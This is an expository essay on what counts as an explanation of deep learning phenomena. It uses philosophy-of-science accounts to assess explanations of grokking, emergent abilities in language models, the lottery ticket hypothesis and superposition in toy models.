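# When a deep learning phenomenon counts as explained

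## What it means to explain something about neural networks

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that works with neural networks, which are mathematical functions containing a very large number of adjustable numbers. Researchers regularly run into behaviour they did not expect, and they call it a phenomenon when other people can repeat the observation. They write many papers about the famous phenomena. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, searched the papers that three large machine learning conferences accepted in 2024 for the names of three phenomena, and their counts add up to 389 papers.

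Many deep learning papers claim to explain a phenomenon, but what they count as an explanation varies widely. Some researchers build a smaller system that behaves the same way. Others prove a theorem about a simplified case, identify the part of a network responsible for the phenomenon, or correctly predict the result of an experiment before anyone runs it. It is not clear whether these are equally good grounds for calling a phenomenon explained.

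### Grokking, and the terms needed to describe it

The phenomenon called grokking is a convenient example because the original experiment is small. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a network to fill in a table of division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96 and wraps round like a clock, so 3 divided by 5 is 20, because 5 × 20 = 100 and 100 is 3 more than 97. Without division by zero, the table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. The researchers trained the network on a random half of the entries and held back the rest. They presented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 4 comes after 3.

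Training data are the examples a network learns from. Test data are the examples held back, and they are used to check whether the network has learned division or only the particular answers it was given. (Power and colleagues call their held-out half a validation set, but the distinction doesn't matter here.) Parameters are the network's adjustable numbers. This network was a small transformer, the design also used in today's language models, with roughly 400,000 parameters, not counting those that encode the symbols.

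Training needs a measure of error, and that measure is the loss. For a task like this one it is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. Gradient descent then lowers the loss on the training data step by step. At each step the computer works out how the loss would respond to a tiny increase in each parameter, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces it:

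θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) is the list of all parameters at step t, L is the training loss, ∇L is the list of its slopes, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Power and colleagues used Adam, a common variant that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. The formula does not include the test data.

A network with enough parameters can overfit, which means it lowers the training loss by memorizing the training data and does badly on other data. People who train networks usually watch for this by tracking the loss on held-out data, and stop training when that loss starts to climb.

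In the division experiment, the network reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training half in under 1,000 steps. On the held-out half, it showed very little sign of learning until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect accuracy only near step one million. The held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell. Anyone following the usual practice would have stopped this run long before it succeeded. Power and colleagues named the late improvement grokking.

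They also measured the median time to 99% held-out accuracy on a different table, which combines rearrangements of five objects. When the training set held between 25% and 30% of the table, removing one more percentage point lengthened that time by 40 to 50%, while the time to fit the training data barely changed. With weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step, the network needed less than half as many examples as it did with most other changes they tried. With larger training sets, the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing mostly disappeared. The network failed on some tables. For x³ + xy² + y, it memorized the examples but never generalized within the time allowed, even with 95% of the table to learn from.

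### A complete description that explains little

A neural network exists on a computer, so a researcher can read every number in it at any moment. In most other sciences, part of the difficulty is seeing what goes on inside the thing under study. Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that, given the parameters and an input, one can calculate every intermediate value, the output, the loss, the slopes, and so the exact change to every parameter at the next step. For the division run, a full record of the parameters alone would be 400 billion numbers, with 400,000 at each of a million steps.

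Jeffares and van der Schaar call this sort of account, which matches the network's behavior exactly, a perfect "explanation" (their quotation marks). They still reject it because, for many open problems, it "doesn't carry utility", meaning that it yields no general principle that would help in building future networks.

That complaint is practical, but a second one applies even for a reader who cares about understanding for its own sake: an accurate record can fail to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guide, which can describe a species accurately without explaining anything about how the bird develops or behaves. A later entry, *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), discusses a case from the philosopher Michael Strevens. A full physical account of a breaking window includes every influence on exactly how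 it shatters, but almost none of them matter to why it broke. The 400 billion numbers have the same fault. Nearly all of them would change if the network started from different random parameters, yet Power and colleagues found late generalization to be typical when training data were scarce. The record contains the few facts that matter to the delay, but does not separate them from the rest.

### Three accounts from the philosophy of science

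Philosophers of science have long studied how explaining a phenomenon differs from describing it accurately. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) gave the account that most later writers start from or argue against, in which an explanation is a deduction. Its conclusion, the explanandum, is a sentence that describes the phenomenon. Its premises state general laws and the particular circumstances. The premises must be true, testable, and sufficient to entail the conclusion, and the conclusion must not follow without the laws.

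Their opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, where the mercury first drops and then rises. The circumstances are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury and that it is now in hot water. The laws are that glass conducts heat poorly and that mercury expands more than glass when heated. It follows that the glass expands first, making room for the mercury to sink, and that the mercury then rises as it heats up and expands more than the glass.

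Hempel and Oppenheim added a requirement that matters a good deal for deep learning. An explanation is fully adequate only if someone who had its premises in time could have used them to predict the event. "The car overturned because a tyre blew out" fails because many cars with blown tyres stay upright, so nobody could have predicted the accident from the blowout alone. An explanation can meet this requirement even if nobody actually made the prediction.

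The complete record of a training run does awkwardly well on this account. The starting parameters, the data and the update rule serve as premises, and the whole accuracy curve follows from them by calculation. One could object that an update rule is part of a computer program, not a law of nature, but philosophers have never agreed on what makes a generalization a law, so the objection does not settle much. If explanation were only deduction, it would be hard to deny that the 400 billion numbers count as one.

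Deducing a fact is not enough to explain it, though. When the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, a flagpole of height h casts a shadow of length s, where h = s × tan θ. At 45 degrees, for example, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow. We can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height and the sun's angle, and this seems to explain the length. We can deduce the height from the shadow and the angle just as strictly, by the same laws of light, but nobody thinks the shadow explains why the pole is ten metres tall. Wesley Salmon, another philosopher, gave a similar example. A man takes birth control pills, no man who takes them gets pregnant, and therefore he does not get pregnant. The deduction is sound, but the pills are not the reason he doesn't get pregnant.

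Woodward (2022), in *Flagpoles anyone?*, resolves the flagpole case by considering what would happen if someone intervened. In his definition, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention on X can affect Y only through X. Sawing a metre off the pole shortens the shadow, but putting up a barrier that alters the shadow leaves the pole unchanged. On this view, a good explanation lets a reader work out how the outcome would have differed in different circumstances. The pills therefore don't explain the outcome, because stopping them would not change it.

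Woodward admits that this will not satisfy everyone. Intervening is itself a way of causing something, so a person who finds causal direction mysterious will find intervention mysterious too. That worry seems fairly remote for work on neural networks, where researchers can intervene almost at will by running the same program again with a single setting changed. Power and colleagues did this in their experiments with weight decay and training set size.

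The idea also gives a clear reason to reject some bad explanations. Jeffares and van der Schaar made one up as a joke. They rounded a network's parameters, counted the prime numbers among them, and showed that the count tracks test performance in one example of grokking and one of double descent (test error that falls, rises to a peak and falls again as a model grows). The count fails to explain performance in much the same way that the shadow's length fails to explain the pole's height. They expect that training a network to contain a different number of primes would accomplish nothing.

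Still, we can know that X makes a difference to Y without knowing how. A randomized trial may establish that a drug cures people without showing how it acts in the body. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, hold that explaining a phenomenon in biology means describing the mechanism behind it. They define a mechanism as entities and their activities, organized so that they regularly take a system from some starting condition to some end condition. For example, when one nerve cell signals to another, it releases molecules that drift across the gap between the cells, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its electrical state. If we write such a sequence as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can say what that activity is.

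Machamer and colleagues confined their claim to neurobiology and molecular biology and left other fields open. Philosophers who like the approach disagree about how much detail it calls for. Carl Craver regards the classic Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse as only a sketch of a mechanism, because it gave channels in the cell membrane a role without specifying how they open and close. His critics answer that leaving detail out can make an explanation better. For neural networks the critics seem to have the stronger case, since every detail is freely available there, and including them all gives the record of 400 billion numbers. Craver asks for *relevant* detail, which is a fair reply, but then most of the work is finding out what is relevant.

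### Four standards

When researchers announce that they have explained a phenomenon in deep learning, the evidence they offer usually meets one or more of these standards:

- Reproduction in a toy model: they build a deliberately small network or task with few ingredients, and the phenomenon appears in it.
- Derivation in a solvable setting: they simplify the learning problem until they can calculate its behaviour mathematically, and the phenomenon follows from the calculation.
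- Identification of a mechanism: they find the parts of a trained network whose interactions produce the behaviour, and confirm this by intervening on those parts.
- Prediction of new cases: they draw from the explanation a consequence that they did not use in building it, and test it afterwards.

The standard of derivation comes almost directly from Hempel and Oppenheim's 1948 paper. The standard of identifying a mechanism combines Machamer and colleagues' parts and activities with Woodward's test by intervention. The standard of prediction is stricter than anything in the 1948 paper, where it was enough that an explanation could have predicted the event. Here, somebody has to make the prediction and risk being wrong. A toy model alone gives a how-possibly explanation, an account of how an effect could arise without evidence that it does arise that way in the case at issue.

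A toy model of grokking has to be very small, since the original experiment was already a miniature. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) dropped the neural network and found grokking in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relation to data, and in Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between examples. An explanation that requires a transformer therefore cannot be right for every case of grokking. These results alone do not show whether the division network was slow to generalize for the same reason as the linear regression.

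A derivation would be more exact, ideally giving a formula for the number of steps between fitting the training data and doing well on the test data. We could use the formula to find which quantities lengthen this delay, such as the share of the table used for training or the initial size of the parameters, and when the delay disappears. The formula would certainly hold for the simplified problem, but we could only conjecture that it holds for the transformer.

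Someone looking for a mechanism would examine the inside of the trained network and try to show how it gets from the symbols for 3 and 5 to the symbol for 20. Power and colleagues plotted part of a network trained on modular addition and saw a hint of structure, in which the arrangement of the numbers reflected the circular order of clock arithmetic. The plot falls well short of showing a mechanism, because nobody had yet changed that structure to see whether the network's answers depended on it. To explain grokking as well as division, researchers would also have to follow the mechanism's parts through training and show why they took so long to form or to take over.

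As for prediction, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, did something close to what the standard requires. They traced grokking to a mismatch in how the two losses depend on the overall size of the parameters. Plotted against that size, the training loss looks like an L and the test loss like a U, so a network with large parameters can fit its training data perfectly while sitting too far up the right arm of the U to do well on anything else. Guided by this picture they induced grokking on images, language and molecules, where it does not normally show up, and removed it from algorithmic tasks like modular arithmetic. Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that the induced cases depend on greatly inflated starting parameters. So the success concerns what happens when someone forces the conditions, and it is weaker evidence about why the delay occurs where nobody has forced them.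 (Liu and colleagues call their account the "LU mechanism", a looser use of the word than the one above, because it concerns the shapes of two loss curves and does not single out parts of a network.)

An account can meet any one of these four standards and miss the other three, so they can't be ranked from toy models at the bottom to predictions at the top. A small network may grok for reasons nobody has worked out, which leaves two unexplained networks instead of one. A mathematician may derive a delay in the limit of infinitely many parameters, where there is no network to train and there are no parts to manipulate, and the derivation may predict nothing that experimenters had not already observed. An analyst may work out exactly how the original network computes division, without simplifying anything, and learn nothing about why it needed 100,000 steps before it began to generalize.

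Prediction is the easiest of these to achieve without the others. If each percentage point of training data removed adds 40 to 50% to the time, then going from 30% of the table to 25% should multiply it by roughly five to eight. A researcher could fit a curve to such measurements and correctly forecast the delay for an untried training set, yet have no idea why there is a delay. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues describe a current example from neuroscience, where deep networks predict the responses of cells in the visual system strikingly well but scientists still dispute whether the networks explain vision. Hempel and Oppenheim held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether the event is already known. They could still reject the fitted curve as an explanation because it is not a general law, but that raises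 again the old problem of defining a law.

Colaço and colleagues suggest asking how much a model contributes to explaining a stated phenomenon, instead of simply whether it explains. On this approach, some explanations of grokking that seem to compete are compatible. A proof about the length of the delay and a detailed account of how the network performs division can both be correct, because the proof concerns the course of training and the account concerns the trained network.

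## Stating the phenomenon precisely and checking that it is real

Applying any of the four standards first requires knowing what the explanation is meant to explain. A statement of the phenomenon, or explanandum, should give the setting in which researchers saw the effect, the measure they used, and the outcome they would have expected instead. Without that expected outcome, or contrast, a question about why the effect occurred is usually incomplete.

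The division network shows how much depends on the contrast. "Why does it grok?" could mean any of these:

- Why did it generalize near step one million, rather than near step 1,000 when it had fitted the training half?
- Why did it generalize at all, rather than stay with memorized answers?
- Why did held-out accuracy climb steeply once it moved, rather than creep up?

An answer to one of these questions may not help with the others. Jeffares and van der Schaar cite an observation by Kumar and colleagues that grokking often looks striking because people plot accuracy, while plots of the loss are less remarkable. That might answer the question about steepness but not the one about delay, because the held-out loss in the original experiment got worse until about step 100,000.

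### When the measure produces the effect

The best-known dispute over a measure concerns emergent abilities in large language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Three-digit addition is a typical example. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, smaller versions of GPT-3 failed at it, but the ability appeared abruptly at 13 billion parameters. The same happened with Google's LaMDA at 68 billion.

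*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) lists studies that use "emergent" in another sense, for abilities such as legal reasoning that nobody explicitly trained the model to have. Whether an ability is emergent in this sense doesn't depend on how suddenly it arrives. The rest of this discussion is only about sudden arrival.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the suddenness often comes from the scoring. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

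L(N) = (N/c)^α, with c positive and α negative

The probability of getting one token right is then p = exp(−L(N)), which also rises smoothly. If an answer has k tokens and the scorer gives credit only when all of them are right, the score is roughly p^k. For an answer of 10 tokens this gives:

| Per-token accuracy | Exact-match score | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.006 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
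| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Halving the errors from four to two barely changes the exact-match score, while reducing them from one to 0.1 raises it by 55 points. The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit this is false, but the formula's curves look much like the published ones.

Small test sets make this problem worse. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.60 would answer about six questions in a thousand correctly, so it would more likely than not score zero on a test of 100 questions. A reader who saw that score would conclude that the model can't do the task at all.

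Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. For the longer answers, exact-match accuracy jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, the models improved smoothly with size. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^k implies.

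Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't query most of the other models, so they used published results from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Of its 39 preferred measures, at most 5 showed any sign of emergence. In a list that Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under one of two measures, exact match or a multiple-choice grade that awards 1 if the right option gets the highest probability and 0 otherwise. BIG-bench often scores a task in several ways, and the other measures mostly showed no jumps, so the percentage doesn't simply reflect researchers using those two measures more than others. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA with the Brier score, which is the squared error of the probabilities a model assigns, its jumps disappeared too.

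They also created jumps where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and rebuild photographs made steadily smaller errors as the networks grew. But when they counted a photograph as rebuilt only if the error fell below a fixed cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

The paper says that only some of the claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and that language models may still have emergent abilities. Its experiments support this claim rather than the stronger one Schaeffer made to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage is due entirely to the choice of metric.

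### Jumps that survive a change of measure

Some critics accepted the arithmetic but rejected the conclusion. Wei replied, according to Quanta Magazine, that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. He has a point, since one wrong digit makes an invoice wrong. But his reply changes the question from whether models improve suddenly to when they become useful. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that the abilities remain unpredictable because the paper gives no way to tell which measures will jump, or when. This seems only half right, because where per-token accuracy follows a smooth curve, one can predict p^k by extending the curve.

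A stronger reply would need to show a jump that remains under a continuous measure. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for one by plotting ability against pre-training loss, a model's average error at predicting text during its main stage of training. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them on twelve benchmarks during training. On eight, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (the exam questions of MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and school maths problems in English and Chinese), the models did no better than guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to improve. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well.

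Du and colleagues still found the threshold on the exam questions when they switched to continuous measures. One of these was the Brier score, which had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps, and here it did start to improve before the threshold. They note that with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a randomly chosen option has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better), while one that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75. The score can therefore halve without the model knowing any more about the answers, and before the threshold the models did no better than 0.75. So a smooth Brier curve may be weaker evidence against a jump than it looks.

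A threshold in the loss can also produce the pattern that Wei and colleagues described. If every model trains on the same amount of text, its loss is roughly

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, with N₀ and α positive here

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove. If an ability needs a loss below η, only models with more than N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α) parameters will have it. A smaller model could still get there by training on more text. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports something similar in a toy task, where networks of different sizes all acquired a recall ability at a loss of about 0.065. In a separate comparison the smallest network was an exception, making the transition at a loss about 0.02 higher than the rest.

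Du and colleagues later redefined emergent abilities as those that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. This changes what needs to be explained. The comparison is now between high and low loss rather than between small and large models, and scores start to rise gradually at the threshold instead of jumping. The four benchmarks may be harder than the rest, as Du and colleagues suggest, but neither that nor their results explain why the threshold is at a loss of 2.2.

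Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, questioned both sides' habit of training only one model at each size. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. A seed is a number that fixes the random parts of a training run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks grew. A researcher with a single run at each size would see a jump at whatever size the run happened to land in the successful cluster.

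The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer, so strict scoring did not create them. They also found clusters in a real language model, the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, after resetting its last part with 80 different seeds and training it further on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Only some runs relearned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, whereas the 1.5-billion-parameter version relearned it every time. These experiments tested whether a partly reset model recovers a skill, mostly that of answering in the right format, so the results may not carry over to training from scratch.

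Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, did study training from scratch, using ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, of Pythia, a public family of language models with saved copies from throughout training. They measured the probability of a single correct token, so there was no p^k to exaggerate the change. The probability stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring saved copies, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing of the jump varied between seeds and was earlier, on average, in larger models. Giving the copy from just before the jump some of the later copy's attention patterns, which control how much the model draws on each earlier token, could bring much of the improvement forward, so in these cases something inside the network had changed.

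Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested one example at a time, because different examples jump at slightly different moments. Averaging over many examples can blur these jumps into a smooth curve, hiding sudden changes just as exact-match scoring can create them.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports jumps at the same point in several continuous measures, including the length of the words a model produces. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases of emergence but not all, and leaves open which of the rest reflect a real change of mechanism. That seems right, but much of the best evidence for real jumps concerns loss or training time, while the original claim was about model size, so this evidence doesn't show that the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic was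 real.

### When explaining an effect away explains it

Explaining an effect away means showing that the observation has a different source from the one people supposed. Whether this counts as explaining depends on the contrast in the question being asked. The formula p^k gives a good answer to "Why does GPT-3's exact-match score on addition jump, rather than climb steadily?" because it gives the shape of the curve. Rescoring the same outputs is a very clean intervention, since it can't affect the model. The researchers also used the idea to produce jumps in networks that process images. This is a real explanation of the jump, so there is no need to look for a sudden reorganization inside GPT-3 to account for that particular curve.

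Why larger models get more digits right is a different question, which Schaeffer and colleagues did not answer. They assumed for illustration that performance per token improves smoothly, citing other people's measurements.

To explain a jump away, a researcher should show that a smoother measure tracks the same ability and that the original measure turns gradual improvement in that ability into the observed jump. A smooth curve alone is not enough because, as the ponds and the Brier score show, a measure can be smooth because it averages over many sudden changes or responds to something other than the ability. Showing only that the smoother measure tracks the same ability leaves the jump unexplained, and a researcher who shows neither has only plotted the results differently.

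### The lottery ticket hypothesis and its proof

Even when an effect is real, later researchers can restate it in a form they can handle and end up explaining a different effect. This can be called drift of the explanandum. Small cases are common. For example, Zhao and colleagues cite Schaeffer and colleagues for the statement that 8% of the sharpest BIG-bench cases remain emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed abilities appeared under two measures, but they did not show that the rest would still look emergent under other measures.

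The lottery ticket hypothesis is a larger case. Frankle and Carbin proposed it in 2019, and Jeffares and van der Schaar state it carefully as the claim that any dense network with random starting parameters contains a smaller subnetwork, the winning ticket, that will match the whole network's accuracy if trained on its own for at most the same number of steps. To find a winning ticket, researchers train the whole network, delete the connections that a standard pruning rule marks as unimportant, reset the remaining parameters to their starting values, and train again. This procedure saves no effort, since it requires training the whole network first, but it does show that winning tickets exist.

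In *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), Malach and colleagues proved that a random network, if it is large enough compared with a target network, contains a subnetwork that, without any training, does roughly as well as the target.

Deleting connections is a way of choosing among random numbers. Suppose the target network has a parameter of 0.37, and the random network has 500 candidates for it, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Each candidate has a 1% chance of falling within 0.01 of 0.37, so the chance that none does is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. We can then keep a candidate that does, delete the others, and repeat this for every parameter. The random network must be much larger than the target because each parameter needs many candidates. A full proof also has to control how the small errors add up from layer to layer.

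| | Hypothesis of 2019 | Theorem of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Which network? | Any dense network with random starting parameters | A random network much larger than the target |
| Is the subnetwork trained? | Yes, on its own | No |
| What must it match? | The whole network after training | The target network, approximately |

The theorem about the untrained version does not establish the original hypothesis for every dense network. People often call the untrained version the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, which suggests that it includes the original, and a subnetwork that is already good without training does meet the original's limit on training steps. But the theorem guarantees such a subnetwork only if the random network is far larger than a target network that is as accurate as the trained whole. For an ordinary network, there may be no target that is both small enough and accurate enough.

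The larger difference is that the theorem doesn't involve training. People were surprised that a winning ticket, though sparse, trained as well as the dense network rather than worse. An explanation would have to address training, and perhaps why those particular starting values suit it. The theorem instead gives a good reason to expect useful subnetworks in enormous random networks.

Even so, in a critique of how the field handles explanations, Jeffares and van der Schaar cite the work of Malach and colleagues as theoretical support when they write that the evidence "strongly indicates that the phenomenon exists broadly and the hypothesis holds". They also cite experiments, so their conclusion may well be right. But the proof by Malach and colleagues supports it less than the sentence suggests, and a reader who trusted the sentence would probably think someone had proved Frankle and Carbin's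 claim.

### Does an account of an induced effect explain the original?

The setting can also drift while the wording stays the same. In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues obtained grokking on images of handwritten digits by making two unusual choices. They cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and multiplied the starting parameters by a constant greater than 1. With 1,000 film reviews and starting parameters six times the usual size, the network fitted its training data within about 100 steps and began to generalize at around step 1,000. For molecules, they tripled the starting parameters. None of these tasks showed grokking at the standard starting size.

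Their account also predicts how long the delay should last. Once the network has fitted its training data, the slope of the training loss is nearly zero and weight decay does most of the remaining work. If the overall size of the parameters starts at w₀ and shrinks at rate γ, then

w(t) ≈ w₀e^(−γt)

and it reaches the size w_c at which the network generalizes after a time t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/γ. Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay. Liu and colleagues confirmed this relation on the digits over a limited range of weight decay, and over roughly a hundredfold range in a transformer that learned modular addition.

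In the digits experiment, Liu and colleagues caused the delay themselves by enlarging the starting parameters, whereas networks trained on modular arithmetic grok from ordinary starting parameters. Liu and colleagues call the enlarged start "a bit artificial" and accept that it does not explain why networks grok arithmetic but not digits under standard conditions.

To close the gap, Liu and colleagues also propose that a network needs large parameters to fit the addition table while it represents numbers arbitrarily, but much smaller ones once its representation reflects the structure of addition. If so, parameters of ordinary starting size would be too large for the solution that generalizes. In a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 113, the overall size of the parameters did rise while the network was overfitting, then fell below its starting value as the network generalized.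 When Liu and colleagues started with smaller parameters and held the overall size constant, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

We learn more about the original phenomenon from this last experiment than from all those on images, reviews and molecules, because it removes the delay in nearly the setting where Power and colleagues found it. Without it, the runs that started with enlarged parameters would give only a how-possibly explanation of the original phenomenon. The experiment is good evidence that parameter size matters in that setting, but it doesn't show that size alone caused the delay. Holding the size constant might also change which representation the network learns and how quickly. If it does, the experiment doesn't meet Woodward's definition of an intervention, which requires the change to act only through size.

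### A checklist

Before judging how good an explanation is, a reader can check the following:

- Write down the explanandum in one sentence, with its setting, measure and contrast. If the paper offers several contrasts, decide which one its evidence addresses.
- Look for the same outputs scored in a way that gives partial credit, and make sure the new score still tracks the same ability.
- See whether there were enough test questions to tell a low score from zero, and enough random seeds to tell a trend from luck.
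- For language models, see whether the effect persists with different prompts and at different levels of difficulty, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends.
- Put the discoverers' sentence next to the one that the explanation supports. Where they differ, work out whether the later sentence implies the earlier one.
- If a paper cites a theorem as support, read the theorem's conditions, especially the size of the network and whether any training takes place.
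- If researchers had to force the effect to appear, look for a test in the setting where it first appeared unforced.

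## Judging an explanation that reproduces the phenomenon in a toy model

When a phenomenon appears in a toy model, the model's few ingredients are enough to produce it, at least in that setting. Something else may have produced it in the original network, because an effect can have more than one sufficient cause. Burning down a test house with a dropped cigarette would prove that a cigarette is enough to do it, but an investigator would still not know why another house burned.

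A how-possibly explanation of this kind is most useful when people doubt that the proposed mechanism could produce the effect, and adds little when everyone already agrees that it could.

Philosophers disagree about whether a very simple model can do more. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argued in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014) that it can, even if it gets nearly every detail of the real system wrong. One of their examples treats a fluid as particles hopping between the points of a grid. Real fluids don't work this way, but the model reproduces their large-scale flow. In their view, the model explains that flow because physicists can also show that the small-scale details make no difference to it, rather than because the model resembles real fluids on a large scale. The grid and real fluids therefore belong to one class of systems that all flow alike.

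Alexander Reutlinger, Dominik Hangleiter and Stephan Hartmann were more cautious in *Understanding (with) Toy Models* (2018). They argued that a toy model can show how things actually happen if it is a simplified application of a well-confirmed theory, like Newton's mechanics applied to the sun and a single planet. A model that isn't based on such a theory, like Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of how neighbourhoods become segregated, shows only how things could happen.

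Most toy models in deep learning seem to stand alone, because there is no well-confirmed general theory of trained networks for them to simplify. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that one is emerging, and compare solvable network models to the hydrogen atom. But physicists trust what they learn about larger atoms from hydrogen because quantum mechanics covers both. Until deep learning has a theory like that, researchers can follow Batterman and Rice and change a toy model's details to check whether the effect persists.

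### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A neuron in an artificial network is a single unit of a layer, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. Some neurons in image networks respond to one kind of thing, such as curves or dog snouts, but many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites a neuron that Chris Olah and colleagues described in 2017, which responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. The phenomenon to explain is why such neurons are polysemantic.

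The best-known answer is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to demonstrate it clearly. The paper uses "feature" for a property of the input, such as the presence of a floppy ear, and assumes that a network represents each feature as a direction in a layer's activation space. A layer with m neurons can hold only m directions at right angles to each other. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more than m features by letting the directions overlap. Reading off one feature then picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. If features are rarely active together, interference is also rare, and representing the extra features may be worth the interference that remains.

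Their toy model takes a list x of n made-up features. Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to rebuild it:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction for feature i, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the squared error, weighting more important features more heavily.

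The smallest interesting case has two equally important features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is active with probability p. One option is to keep the first feature and always guess the average, p/2, for the second. The cost is the variance of the second feature:

p/3 − p²/4

The other option is to store both with weights +1 and −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂ and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only the first feature is active, at 0.7, the outputs are 0.7 and 0, which is correct. If the features are 0.7 and 0.4, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, and both are wrong by 0.4. Whenever both features are active, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average. Both features are active with probability p², so the expected total squared error is p²/3.

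| p | Keep one, guess the other | Store both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.213 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Storing both features gives a lower error when p is below 4/7. The exact threshold isn't important, because it changes with the details of the setup. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a version where active features always equal 1 and the network guesses zero for the missing one, and the threshold is 1/2. If the network guessed the average instead, it would be 1/3. In all these versions, storing both is better when features are rare, because the error from dropping a feature shrinks in proportion to p, while the error from storing both shrinks in proportion to p². This advantage depends on the ReLU. Without it, the one stored number can account for at most half the variance of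 each feature, which in total is no better than keeping one feature and dropping the other.

This calculation compares two fixed strategies, but a trained network could find a better one. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the version without b exactly. The best weights were often close to one of the fixed strategies but not identical to it. When features were common and both important, he also found a solution that Elhage and colleagues had not considered, with both weights near 0.71. This network stores only the sum of the features, so it cannot separate them. Each output is the average of the two, and the loss is again p/3 − p²/4. That is lower than the loss from keeping one feature, which is p/3 without b to supply a good guess.

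Elhage and colleagues also trained the model with five features and two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and ignored the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions. Penalizing the size of the hidden activations also removed superposition but raised the loss.

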